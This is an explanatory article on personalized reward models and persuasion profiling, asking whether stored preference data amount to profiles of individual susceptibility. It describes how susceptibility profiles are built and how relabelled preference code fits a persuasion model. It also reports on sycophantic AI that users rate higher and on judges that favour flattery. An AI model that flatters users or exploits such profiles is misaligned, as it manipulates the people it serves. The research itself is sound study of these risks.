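# Personalized Reward Models as Profiles of Individual Susceptibility

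## How a reward model is fitted to one person

A personalized reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which answers one particular person will prefer. Reward models are a standard tool for training large language models, the programs behind chatbots. An ordinary reward model scores an answer using only the prompt and the answer, while a personalized one also takes the user into account. Developers can train or steer an assistant to produce answers that score well. To personalize the scores, the system must keep some record of the person, which raises the safety question of whether a model of what pleases someone also shows how to flatter, persuade or mislead them. The answer depends partly on what these models store and how well they predict anything about an individual.

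### Learning from comparisons

The raw material is usually a comparison. Someone reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. A developer collects many such choices and fits a model that gives every answer a number, the reward, so that chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. The link between rewards and choices is nearly always a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

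P(answer 1 over answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the probability to 0.73, and a lead of three points raises it to 0.95. The formula assumes that people sometimes pick the answer they like less, and that they do so more often when the two rewards are close. The developer fits the model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes this as minimizing the sum of −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) over all pairs, where r⁺ is the reward of the chosen answer and r⁻ is the reward of the rejected one.

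Only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt affects the predicted choice. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerSPL* that adding 100 points to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged. If an answer to one prompt scores 101 and an answer to another scores 1, the scores therefore don't show which answer the user liked more.

Once fitted, the reward model scores answers in place of the human judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well. Developers can also use the reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N sampling, they generate N candidate answers and return the one with the highest reward. In reward-guided decoding, they add a multiple of the reward to the language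 model's log-probability for each likely next word fragment and choose the fragment with the highest total.

### Adding the user

Most reward models come from pooled training, in which the developer combines everyone's comparisons and learns a single scale. This works when people agree, but a small example shows what happens when they don't.

Suppose answers differ in two features, depth (how far an answer goes into the matter) and affirmation (how much it endorses and encourages the user). A user's reward for an answer is the answer's depth times the user's weight on depth, plus the answer's affirmation times the user's weight on affirmation. User A has a weight of 1.0 on depth and 0.2 on affirmation, and user B has a weight of 0.3 on depth and 1.4 on affirmation.

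| | Depth | Affirmation | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Answer 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.24 |

For A the difference is 0.36, so A chooses answer 1 with probability 0.59. For B the difference is −0.83, which gives a probability of 0.30. If a pooled model is trained on equal numbers of choices by A and B, answer 1 wins 45 percent of the time, so the model ranks answer 2 first for everyone, including A.

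In the same example, the users' inconsistency limits how much accuracy personalization can add. A perfect model of A would predict answer 1 every time and still miss 41 percent of A's choices on this pair. Perfect models of both users would be right 64 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the pooled model. An accuracy in the sixties can therefore result from a bad model or an inconsistent user. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the users' own consistency the room for personalization, and found that it varies enormously between datasets.

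One pair also provides little information about the weights behind a choice. Even if A chose between these two answers endlessly, the choices would determine only one quantity, 0.5 times the depth weight minus 0.7 times the affirmation weight. Someone with a weight of 0.72 on depth and 0 on affirmation would choose in exactly the same way. Telling the two people apart requires pairs whose features differ in other proportions.

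### What each design stores

Each user provides few comparisons, because each one requires reading and weighing two answers. The designs differ mainly in how much they use other users' data to make up for this, and therefore in what they store about each user. Here, "user model" means whatever a design stores about a user.

The most direct design trains a separate reward model on each user's comparisons, without using other users' comparisons. The record of each person is then an entire set of network parameters. Dong and colleagues tried this with a language model of seven billion parameters and found it a strong baseline, second only to a method that trains one shared model together with a learned representation of each user. The shared method did up to 6 percent better. But their datasets had thousands of comparisons per user, and a separate model trained on only a handful memorizes them.

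Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents each person as a short list of numbers called a user vector. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes the method's two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads a user's comparisons and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the vector. The decoder takes a vector drawn from that distribution, along with a prompt and an answer, and returns a reward. Training favors vectors that make the user's choices probable and penalizes distributions that are far from a standard bell curve, which discourages memorization. Adding a new user requires running their comparisons through the encoder, but no further training. The method can fail without any obvious sign because the decoder sometimes learns to compute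 rewards without using the vector.

A third family works like the example of A and B. The system learns K base reward functions that all users share, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of them:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, φ₁ to φ_K are the shared functions, and the weights w_u1 to w_uK are the only parts specific to user u. K can be very small. Cai and colleagues used two base functions, so they represent each person with two numbers. Their method, meta reward modeling, also learns starting weights that are meant to need only one adjustment on a new user's comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines this idea with the previous one by using an encoder to infer a new user's weights from a small reference set.

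LoRe, a widely used method of this family, requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so with a single base function nobody can dislike what somebody else likes. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, allowed negative weights. In a test with one base function and artificial users with opposed tastes, their method was 89 percent accurate, while LoRe was 51 percent accurate, which is about chance. They also note that the base functions are not unique, because one can mix them together and adjust the weights to match without changing any reward. Depth and affirmation are names chosen for the example, and in a real system a stored weight of 1.4 means nothing without the shared functions it multiplies.

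Those functions in turn depend on who the other users are. Kang (2026) proved in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that a system of this kind learns at the best possible rate only if the users' weights, taken together, cover every direction of reward that could change which answer is best. If no earlier user cared about affirmation, the system would never learn to represent it, and no choice of weights could describe B.

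Soft tokens put the user inside the language model's input. A language model converts each word fragment, or token, into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft token is a list of the same form that corresponds to no word and that training can adjust freely. In Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, each user has ten of them, which the system places in front of the prompt. It builds them from a bank of shared components and a weight vector for the user, so the personal part is once again a list of weights. Unknown users get a generic set. There is no separate reward model here. The method trains the language model directly on the comparisons, and the reward is implicit in how much more probable an answer becomes than it was before training. (When 530 people tried the result, they liked it only marginally better than a model from pooled training.)

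The last design describes the user in ordinary language. This text profile can be given to a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score. P-GenRM, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), takes a sample of a user's past choices and any preferences the user has stated. It uses these to write a persona suited to the current conversation, derives weighted criteria, and scores the candidate answers against them. It also sorts users into 50 prototypes so that it can use the preferences of similar people. Those preferences are a poor substitute for the person's own. When P-GenRM scored answers using only the preferences of eight similar users, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 72.7 to 66.9 percent.

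### How many comparisons, and how accurate

Researchers ask a new user for anything from five comparisons to a few hundred. Xu and colleagues used 12 per new user on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. Cai and colleagues allowed 50 on Reddit TLDR, a collection of judgments on summaries of Reddit posts. Dong and colleagues tested 30, 100 and 300. Within that range, a method trained across many users to generalize from few examples performed almost as well as models given all of a user's data. However, that test used simulated users, whose answers never contradict each other.

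That difference appears throughout the accuracy figures. Each row below gives the share of held-out comparisons predicted correctly for new users, first by a pooled model and then by the best personalized method in the same study.

| Benchmark | Users | Pooled | Best personalized | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | simulated | 89.0% | 95.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | simulated | 63.2% | 71.2% | Xu and colleagues |
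| Chatbot Arena | real | 78.1% | 81.0% | Xu and colleagues |
| Reddit TLDR | real | 67.8% | 69.6% | Cai and colleagues |
| PRISM | real | 64.2% | 65.2% | Cai and colleagues |

Personalization yields gains of six to eight points for simulated users but only one to three for real ones. Even the Chatbot Arena figure overstates the benefit, because the best method was also trained on a large set of unlabeled answers that the other methods did not have. LoRe, which has the same reward architecture but did not use those answers, reached 78.4 percent, about the same as the pooled model. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that no personalized method matched the pooled model's 64.5 percent on PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries. The best reached 62.7 percent. On a subset of PRISM chosen for its scope for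 personalization, P-GenRM reached 65.3 percent, compared with 63.3 for a pooled model, and 68.1 when it averaged many assessments.

Personalized RewardBench tries to isolate personal taste. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with questions accompanied by the asker's earlier posts and a list of what the asker wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer to meet those criteria and another to avoid meeting them, which produced 2,830 pairs. Human raters found both kinds of answer good in general, but on the personal criteria they scored the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The highest accuracy by any model in any of the three subject areas was 75.9 percent, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuned personalized models did worse, with variational preference learning ranging from 58 to 67 percent. They were at a disadvantage because the benchmark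 has only one question per user and the researchers had to adapt the methods to it.

Gemini got its score without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between what individuals want and what everybody wants. The rejected answers were also rated about half a point lower on helpfulness, which would help a judge that knew nothing about the user. Adding the user's raw history to the reward model's input made it less accurate, but accuracy improved when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria. A reward model given the true criteria is almost always right, so the hard part is inferring them from the user's history.

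The sharpest test of the personal component is the one by Eldagla and colleagues. They split each user's weights into a part common to the population and a personal deviation, fitted both, and then deleted the deviation. On 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each, accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For newcomers with five comparisons, fitting a deviation made predictions 1.2 points worse than treating them as average. Perhaps the method just cannot find individual tastes, so the researchers planted some. With an artificial preference added to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent on the same number of comparisons per user. Strong individual tastes of that form would have shown up. Weaker ones, or ones that a weighted sum cannot express, might not. (They also could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies, which its developers traced to a preprocessing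 bug.)

On present evidence, then, most of what a personalized reward model gets right about real users is what those users have in common.

### Ranking answers and writing them

All these figures measure whether a model picks the right answer from an existing pair. An assistant has to write a new answer, and success at picking answers only weakly predicts success at writing them.

Rezk and colleagues tested this with researchers' abstracts and the titles those researchers had given them. A language model wrote a title for each abstract under the guidance of various reward models, and the score was the overlap in words with the real title. The pooled reward model ranked 85 percent of title pairs correctly and LoRe 66 percent. Yet with a seven-billion-parameter language model, titles guided by the pooled model scored 45.96 and those guided by LoRe 45.97, compared with 45.46 without any reward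 model. The pooled model itself scored the guided title above the unguided one in 99.9 percent of cases, so a reward model's scores for titles it guided are weak evidence that they are better. Scientific titles leave limited room for taste, and LoRe kept its advantage on Reddit summaries, where the users differed in one simple matter of style. After the researchers combined its rewards with the language model's own probabilities, LoRe still ranked 81 percent of pairs correctly, against about 60 percent for the pooled model.

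Other measurements also show only a loose link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting text. Ma and colleagues ranked reward models by benchmark accuracy and again by the quality of the answers they led to. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean identical order. This is a clear advance on older benchmarks, as they say, but the correlations are too low to be a safe basis for choosing a reward model. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that, on product and business reviews, giving each user another user's fitted parameters changed the quality of the selected text by at most 0.0008 on a scale of word overlap from 0 to 1.

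The two-user example suggests one reason. Suppose the candidates include a third answer with depth 0.9 and affirmation 0.8. Its reward is 1.06 for A and 1.39 for B, the highest for both. Best-of-N sampling then returns this answer to both users, even though they rank the first two answers in opposite order and regardless of how accurate their personal weights are. Reward-guided decoding has the further problem of using a model trained on finished sentences to score unfinished ones.

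In the title experiment, Rezk and colleagues also tested a simpler method that uses no reward model. They retrieved a few of the user's past choices and placed them in the language model's context. With models of three billion parameters or more, this beat every reward-guided method, scoring 48.9 at seven billion. Similarly, according to Kirk and colleagues, deployed assistants typically personalize by inserting information about the user into the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the conversation. Training a separate language model for every customer would cost too much, and generating many candidates for each reply would be too slow.

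Fitted weights and user vectors are therefore used mostly in research. A deployed assistant is more likely to store a text note that B likes encouragement, and how that note affects its answers depends on how the underlying language model was trained.

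## What a susceptibility profile is and how it differs from a record of preferences

A note that B likes encouragement describes B's taste in answers, but someone who wants to sell B a course needs to know whether encouragement makes B more likely to buy it. Taste and persuadability may be correlated in practice, but they are different quantities that take different data to estimate.

### Two definitions

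A preference record estimates how a user ranks answers. Formally, it is the personalized reward function r_u(x, y), fitted to predict which answers the user picks. The fit doesn't use any data on what the user believes or does after reading an answer.

A susceptibility profile estimates how far each kind of influence changes a belief or an act, compared with a neutral message. Write Y_u(m) for the outcome when user u receives message m. The outcome might be 1 if the user accepts an offer and 0 otherwise, or it might be a rating of how strongly the user believes a claim. Let m₀ be a neutral message, and let m_k be a message that makes the same request with influence k added, such as praise or an expert's endorsement. The user's susceptibility to k is then

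s_u(k) = E[Y_u(m_k)] − E[Y_u(m₀)]

where E stands for the average over many occasions. The profile is the list of these numbers for all the kinds of influence under study. A negative number means that the influence backfires with this person.

Susceptibility is a causal quantity, the difference between what happens after one message and what would have happened after another. The user receives only one of the two messages on any occasion, so nobody can observe this difference directly. The usual remedy is to choose randomly between the two kinds of message on many occasions and compare the average outcomes.

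Preference data are causal data too, since picking an answer is a response to a text, but the effect they record is the pick. A user may choose the flattering answer and ignore its advice, while another who chooses the dry answer may still follow the flattering one's advice when it is the only one offered.

The two users from the earlier example show how much the records can differ. Suppose an assistant recommends many paid courses to A and B over a long period and randomly varies the wording. The table gives the share of recommendations each user accepts (the numbers are invented).

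| | Neutral wording | With praise | With "most people take this one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

A's susceptibility to praise is 0.12 and B's is 0.02, although B's reward weight on affirmation is seven times A's. B enjoys praise but decides about courses on other grounds. The neutral column shows that B accepts more recommendations than A even without praise. With praise, B accepts 42 percent and A accepts 32 percent, so a seller who logged only acceptances would wrongly conclude that praise works better on B.

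Estimating these numbers for one person takes a lot of data. With ten recommendations in each wording, the standard error of A's 0.12 would be about 0.19, which is larger than the effect. With a hundred in each, it would be about 0.06. Systems that estimate susceptibility therefore rely heavily on other people's responses, much as personalized reward models do.

Susceptibility, as defined here, is not necessarily a weakness. A person who changes her mind when she sees good evidence is highly susceptible to evidence, and she doesn't need protection from it. Whether an influence is manipulative depends on more than the size of its effect.

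### Persuasion profiling

The idea of storing such estimates predates today's chatbots. Kaptein and Eckles (2010), in *Selecting Effective Means to Any End*, called it persuasion profiling. In *Means based adaptive persuasive systems* (2011), Kaptein, Duplinsky and Markopoulos define a persuasion profile as "estimates of an individual user's susceptibility to different persuasive strategies". The strategies usually come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's list: reciprocity, scarcity, authority, commitment, consensus and liking.

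Kaptein and Eckles contrasted this with ordinary personalization, which adapts the end, as when a music service recommends different songs to different listeners. A persuasion profile adapts the means, so the service might present the same song to one listener as a critic's choice and to another as a hit. They argued that because the means do not depend on the end, a system trained in one context can work in another that its users never expected. A profile learned while selling books might help to sell insurance or a political candidate. They also argued that such a system does not need to tell people it is adapting to them, and generally does worse if it does. The 2011 experiments support this second point, since disclosing the persuasive intent could reduce compliance.

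The distinction between ends and means does not quite match the distinction between preference and susceptibility. B's weight on affirmation is about how an answer is given, and it carries over from courses to insurance as easily as a persuasion profile would, but it does not measure the effect affirmation has on B.

A susceptibility profile is only worth building if people differ in what persuades them. In *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, Kaptein and Eckles (2012) had 179 students rate science fiction novels, each shown with a supposed reason for its selection, such as "Over a million copies sold!" Appeals to authority and consensus raised ratings on average, while appeals to scarcity had no reliable effect. Yet the estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41 percent of the students, and significantly negative for 13 percent. These percentages are probably too high,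 because each student saw only two books with a consensus message and two with a control message, so a dislike of those books could be mistaken for a dislike of the message.

In a second study, 70 students visited a mock online bookstore once a week for three weeks. The differences between them lasted across the sessions, which rules out passing moods as the main explanation. Every book came with one of the three strategies, so the study could compare which strategy worked better for whom, but couldn't measure any of them against a neutral message. Personality questionnaires explained only part of the variation, which is a reason to measure responses directly.

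### Field trials

*Personalizing persuasive technologies* (Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes explicit profiles, which come from questionnaires, from implicit ones, which come from behavior. Field trials have used both.

The best-known explicit profile comes from the Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale, a questionnaire that Kaptein, de Ruyter and colleagues validated on 215 people in *Adaptive Persuasive Systems* (2012). They then used it to choose text messages meant to reduce snacking. Participants kept a food diary for two weeks and received one message a day in the second week. The messages used either the persuasive strategy that best suited the participant's scores, the one that suited them worst, or a random one. In the original analysis of 73 people, the best-suited messages reduced snacking more than the other two kinds.

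*Persuasive Messages* (Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch, 2014) reanalyzed the data. It included only the 55 people who made at least two diary entries each week, and its statistical model allowed for differences in people's usual snacking.

| Strategy used | People | Unhealthy snacks per day, week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | 21 | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| Random | 18 | 1.14 | 0.47 |
| Worst match | 16 | 1.21 | 1.27 |

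Well-matched messages did clearly better than badly matched ones but slightly worse than random ones, though the latter difference was not significant. Mayer and colleagues suspect that a strategy becomes less effective when the same person sees it every day. The questionnaire seems to have been more useful for identifying what to avoid than what works best. Since no group received neutral messages, some of the drop may come simply from getting a daily text about snacking.

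Implicit profiles are based on people's behavior rather than a questionnaire. Kaptein (2011), in *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, built what he believed to be the first working system to use them, and reported that it brought in more revenue than a non-adaptive version. Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen (2018), in *Automated adaptive selling*, developed the method for online retailers as a substitute for a salesperson who adjusts the pitch to the customer.

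The clearest example of the mechanics is a trial in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) with 1,129 users of an activity monitor, who had to connect the device to a computer to upload their data. Users who hadn't done this for three days got an email reminder, and another after six days. The reminder was either neutral or contained an extra passage appealing to scarcity, authority or consensus. A reminder counted as a success if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

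For each user, the system stored an estimated success rate for each of the four types of message. After n messages of one type and k successes, the estimate was

(k + Mμ) / (n + M)

where μ is the starting estimate and M is the number of observations that the starting estimate is worth. Authority started at 0.52, with so much uncertainty that M was only about 1.5. A single failure therefore lowered the estimate to 0.31, and a single success raised it to 0.71. To pick the next message, the system drew a random value from the probability distribution for each type and sent the type with the highest draw. That way, a strategy with few trials behind it still got a chance.

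These stored numbers are success rates, not susceptibilities. The difference doesn't affect which message to choose, because subtracting the neutral message's success rate from every strategy's rate leaves their order unchanged. But the subtraction is needed to learn whether a strategy influences the user at all, and it is possible because the trial included a neutral message.

The researchers compared the adaptive system with three alternatives: always sending the neutral reminder, always appealing to authority (the strategy that had scored best in a pretest), and choosing at random.

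| Group | Reminders followed by an upload | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral only | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Authority only | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Adaptive | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The neutral reminder had the highest raw success rate, though the differences between groups were not significant. The evidence for adaptation is that reminders lost their effect more slowly in the adaptive group than in the neutral or authority groups as users received more of them. The difference between the adaptive and random groups could easily be chance (p = 0.13), and so could the overall differences in dropout (p = 0.15). Users in the adaptive group received only about nine reminders each, spread over four types, which is very little to build a profile on. Boredom would explain the slower decline as well as the snacking result, since only the random and adaptive groups received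 varied reminders.

In a pretest, Kaptein and van Halteren asked 80 people how much each message would motivate them. The neutral message scored lowest and the authority message highest, the reverse of their order in upload rates. The people in the pretest were not the people whose uploads were measured, and the upload rates may differ only by chance, but the ratings did not help in choosing an effective message.

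The two trials suggest that people differ in what works on them and that a poorly matched message can fail. Neither gives firm evidence that using a profile works better than simply varying the messages.

### Learning a profile from someone's writing

A language model can look for signs of susceptibility in text that a person wrote for other reasons. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) did this with ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards a "delta" to the comment responsible. The task is to predict whether a comment will earn a delta, given the post, the comment and the poster's earlier writing on Reddit.

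Posters have 784 earlier posts and comments on average, too many to use at once, so the system works in stages. One language model uses the new post to write a search query about the poster. For a post on healthcare policy, the query might be whether the person puts individual autonomy above collective benefit. A search program retrieves the earlier writings that best match the query. A second language model, the profiler, turns these into a short text profile. A third, the predictor, uses the profile, the post and the comment to make a prediction.

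No one knows what the ideal profile of a Reddit user looks like, so Park and colleagues judged each profile by how well it helped a predictor work out what would change the user's mind. They had the profiler write several profiles of the same person from different samples of old posts, then trained it to favor the kind that led to better predictions. They also scored each old post by the success of the profiles it had contributed to, and trained the query writer to find high-scoring posts.

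Two measures of accuracy, F1 and AUC, give rather different impressions of how well this works. F1 balances the share of flagged comments that earned a delta against the share of delta comments that the predictor flags. AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen comment with a delta above a randomly chosen comment without one, so chance is 0.5.

| Predictor | F1 without profile | F1 with profile | AUC without | AUC with |
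|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The larger Llama model's F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.47, but its AUC rose by only 0.03. F1 depends heavily on how readily a model answers yes. When GPT-4o mini received profiles from an older method, its F1 fell from 0.25 to 0.08, while its AUC fell only from 0.64 to 0.62. Much of the Llama model's F1 gain may likewise come from a better threshold for answering yes, with only a modest improvement in telling persuasive comments from unpersuasive ones.

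Park and colleagues also found that no single kind of information helped everywhere. With the smaller Llama model as predictor, notes on how a person reasons were associated with better predictions for posts that judged a political matter, but worse ones for posts that judged a social or moral matter. Profiles limited to demographic facts did poorly throughout. With the larger Llama model, they reached an F1 of 0.38, compared with 0.47 for the trained profiles. Old posts on the same topic as the new one were, if anything, overrepresented among the least useful old posts. These findings cast doubt on the idea of a fixed profile that works for any purpose. If what moves a person depends on the subject, then s_u(k) must also include a variable for context, and a value measured in a bookstore may not predict much about how the person would respond in a debate about healthcare.

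The value of an old post also depended on which model used the profile. Usefulness scores from different predictors were almost uncorrelated (between −0.005 and 0.083). A profile tuned this way partly describes the person and partly helps one particular model. Noise in the scores could also produce such low correlations, though, and the experiment does not separate noise from real differences between models.

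Under the definition, this is still only a partial susceptibility profile. Its labels record an outcome that preference data lack, a reported change of mind. But the comments were not randomly assigned, and the system predicts whether a single comment will change someone's mind without estimating the effect of each kind of influence. The people are also unusual because they came to the forum to have their opinions challenged. Many of the deltas presumably reward good arguments.

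### One architecture, two labels

Park and colleagues also ran the same system on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The label was now whether an answer was the user's favorite or clearly below it. F1 rose slightly, from 0.575 to 0.588. The query writer, the profiler and the predictor did the same jobs as before, but because they were trained on ratings instead of deltas, they learned what a person likes rather than what changes a person's mind.

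A reward model can represent either preferences or susceptibility, because the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require the winning message to be the one the user preferred. If a developer replaces the label "the user preferred message 1" with "message 1 changed the user's mind and message 2 did not", the same code fits a model of persuasion. If the data include neutral messages, the user's susceptibility to praise is the score of a praising message minus the score of a neutral one, in log-odds. An inspector who wants to know whether a company has built a preference record or a susceptibility profile therefore has to check the labels, because the architecture will not distinguish the two and the stored numbers or text may not either.

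### Four users

If a user likes confident answers, their preference record gives confidence a positive weight, but it does not show how confidence affects their beliefs. They may find hedging tedious and still check the facts. To measure susceptibility, one would randomly vary whether the same claims are worded confidently or cautiously, then ask how strongly the user believes them. False claims are the most informative, because confident wording should not make them more believable.

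A purchase history full of bestsellers does not prove that the buyer is susceptible to consensus. Popular products may be better, or the buyer may want to read what their friends are reading. If the label "bestseller" appears on every bestseller and nothing else, the history does not show whether the buyer responded to the label or to the product. Showing the label on some occasions and hiding it on others would separate the two. If the person buys more when the label is shown, they are susceptible to it, and a seller can use it to sell them products they would otherwise leave alone.

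A third person asks for praise because they know that encouragement keeps them working. They would say the same after reflection, so this is an endorsed preference and the record of it is correct. Their susceptibility to praise may be zero, as B's nearly is. It may also be large, in which case a salesperson can use the same line in a text profile to influence them, which they may not want even though they want praise.

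The hardest case for the definition is a user with dyslexia who needs short sentences. Short sentences will probably change what this user believes and does, because they let the user follow arguments that would be too hard to read in a dense paragraph. Taken literally, the formula would therefore list "short sentences" as an influence to which the user is highly susceptible. Part of the problem is that a neutral message, m₀, that the user can barely read is a poor baseline. If m₀ is readable, most of the effect disappears. Comparing true claims with false ones also helps. Readable text should help the user accept the true claims and reject the false ones, whereas a bare appeal to popularity pushes belief in both in the same direction. Short sentences are an accessibility need for this user, and a system that provides them gives the user more control over what they believe.

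### Susceptibility and vulnerability

Susceptibility is how far an influence moves someone. Vulnerability also depends on how often that influence is used on them for a harmful end, and how much they stand to lose if it works. Expected harm is roughly the number of such attempts, times the susceptibility, times the loss each time the person gives in.

B's susceptibility to consensus is 0.15. If a bookseller exploits it to push a worthless $15 book, B loses an extra $2.25 on average for each attempt. If a fraudster uses it to sell a fake $10,000 investment, the average extra loss is $1,500. This assumes that B reacts to both offers in the same way, which the ChangeMyView results give some reason to doubt. B is equally susceptible in both situations but far more vulnerable in the second. A trusted friend who looks over every large payment, or a legal right to cancel, would reduce B's vulnerability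 without changing B's susceptibility.

People can also be vulnerable without being especially easy to persuade. The reader with dyslexia may resist praise, authority and consensus better than most, and still sign a bad contract because its terms are in a ten-line sentence. A list of influence strategies would not include the dyslexia, but a text profile might well. A text profile might also note that someone has recently lost her husband and now manages the family savings alone. That note doesn't estimate what would persuade her, but a fraudster could infer from it that she may have a great deal to lose.

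## Whether preference data reveal susceptibility

A fitted reward model stores no facts about a bereavement or the family savings. It stores estimates of which answers a person will pick, and some of those estimates may describe weaknesses all the same. The argument runs as follows:

1. A comparison records how a person reacted to features of a text.
2. Some of those features, such as flattery, length and a confident tone, win approval that the person would not endorse, meaning that they would not stand by it when informed and reflecting.
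3. Training fits whatever predicts the choice, and the data contain no label for endorsement.
4. Some of the learned weights therefore measure susceptibility.

The premises mostly hold, but the last step is flawed because a weight can come from sources other than susceptibility, and the data do not show how much comes from each.

### What a comparison records

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied which features people react to in seven collections of comparisons between answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They measured how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant. Predictions based on about four features per pair achieved two thirds of a full reward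 model's improvement over chance. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request cut an answer's chance of being chosen by 31 points, while headings and lists raised it by 19. When annotators had written down their reasons, 60 percent of the explanations matched a feature the method had found in the pair, compared with 33 percent for random features.

People do react to features, then, but it is easy to misidentify which one. In Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by annotators in five countries, answers that stressed environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as center or left. A model fitted to one of these annotators could give sustainability a negative weight,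 and it would be a mistake to interpret that weight as a trait of the person.

The answers offered also limit what a comparison can record, so a choice between two equally flattering answers provides no information about flattery. A weight on humor learned in one setting may have the wrong sign in another. For example, flippant jokes helped answers on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt them in HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic collected.

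### Approval without endorsement

Flattery is the best-studied case in which people may give approval they would disown. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on it. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the poster in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They then read an AI response that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the second, another 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both experiments, people rated the flattering responses about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the flattering system more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher.

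There is only indirect evidence that participants would not endorse their approval of the flattering assistant. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. They seem to have thought it was impartial, and would presumably have thought less of it had they known its instructions, which they learned only after rating it. But the critical chatbot in the live experiment was not impartial either, since it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of being scolded by a machine, and many people would endorse that dislike.

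The evidence is even weaker for the other suspect features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while changing as little else as possible, and asked three people to judge each pair. On average, answers with more of the feature got slightly less approval (a correlation of −0.12). People split about evenly on the sycophantic answers, although these flattered an imaginary questioner, not the people judging them.

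Preferences for a confident tone differ between datasets. HH-RLHF annotators marked answers down by 14 points for expressing uncertainty, while PRISM participants marked them down by 8 for asserting definitive opinions. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that either preference can be legitimate. Someone who wants uncertainty acknowledged may value intellectual humility, and someone who wants confident assertions may have a different attitude to expertise. So although some people probably approve of some features against their better judgment, a list of suspect features is not enough to identify them.

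### What training adds of its own

The claim about training follows from the loss function, −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), which depends on which answer was preferred but not on why. As Movva and colleagues note, a model can learn a feature that did not cause the choice. If flattering answers in the data also tend to be more accurate, the weight on flattery will partly reflect a preference for accuracy.

This supports the third premise but weakens the conclusion, because a weight may reflect the data or the training process and have little to do with the user. When Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their exaggerated pairs to four reward models, the average correlation between feature and approval was +0.36, against −0.12 for people. The human choices the models had learned from leaned only slightly toward the features. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent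 of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. Yet the trained models disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the jargon pairs.

The researchers then fine-tuned reward models on additional pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the rejected one. Although the people had not changed, the new weights reduced the average gap between the models' and people's rates of favoring exaggerated answers from 20.5 to 10.0 points.

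Flattery is a partial exception, since the reward models favored it about as often as people did. But general-purpose language models used as judges picked the sycophantic answer 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. A generative reward model such as P-GenRM is this kind of language model with a persona added, so it could favor flattery even if its user does not.

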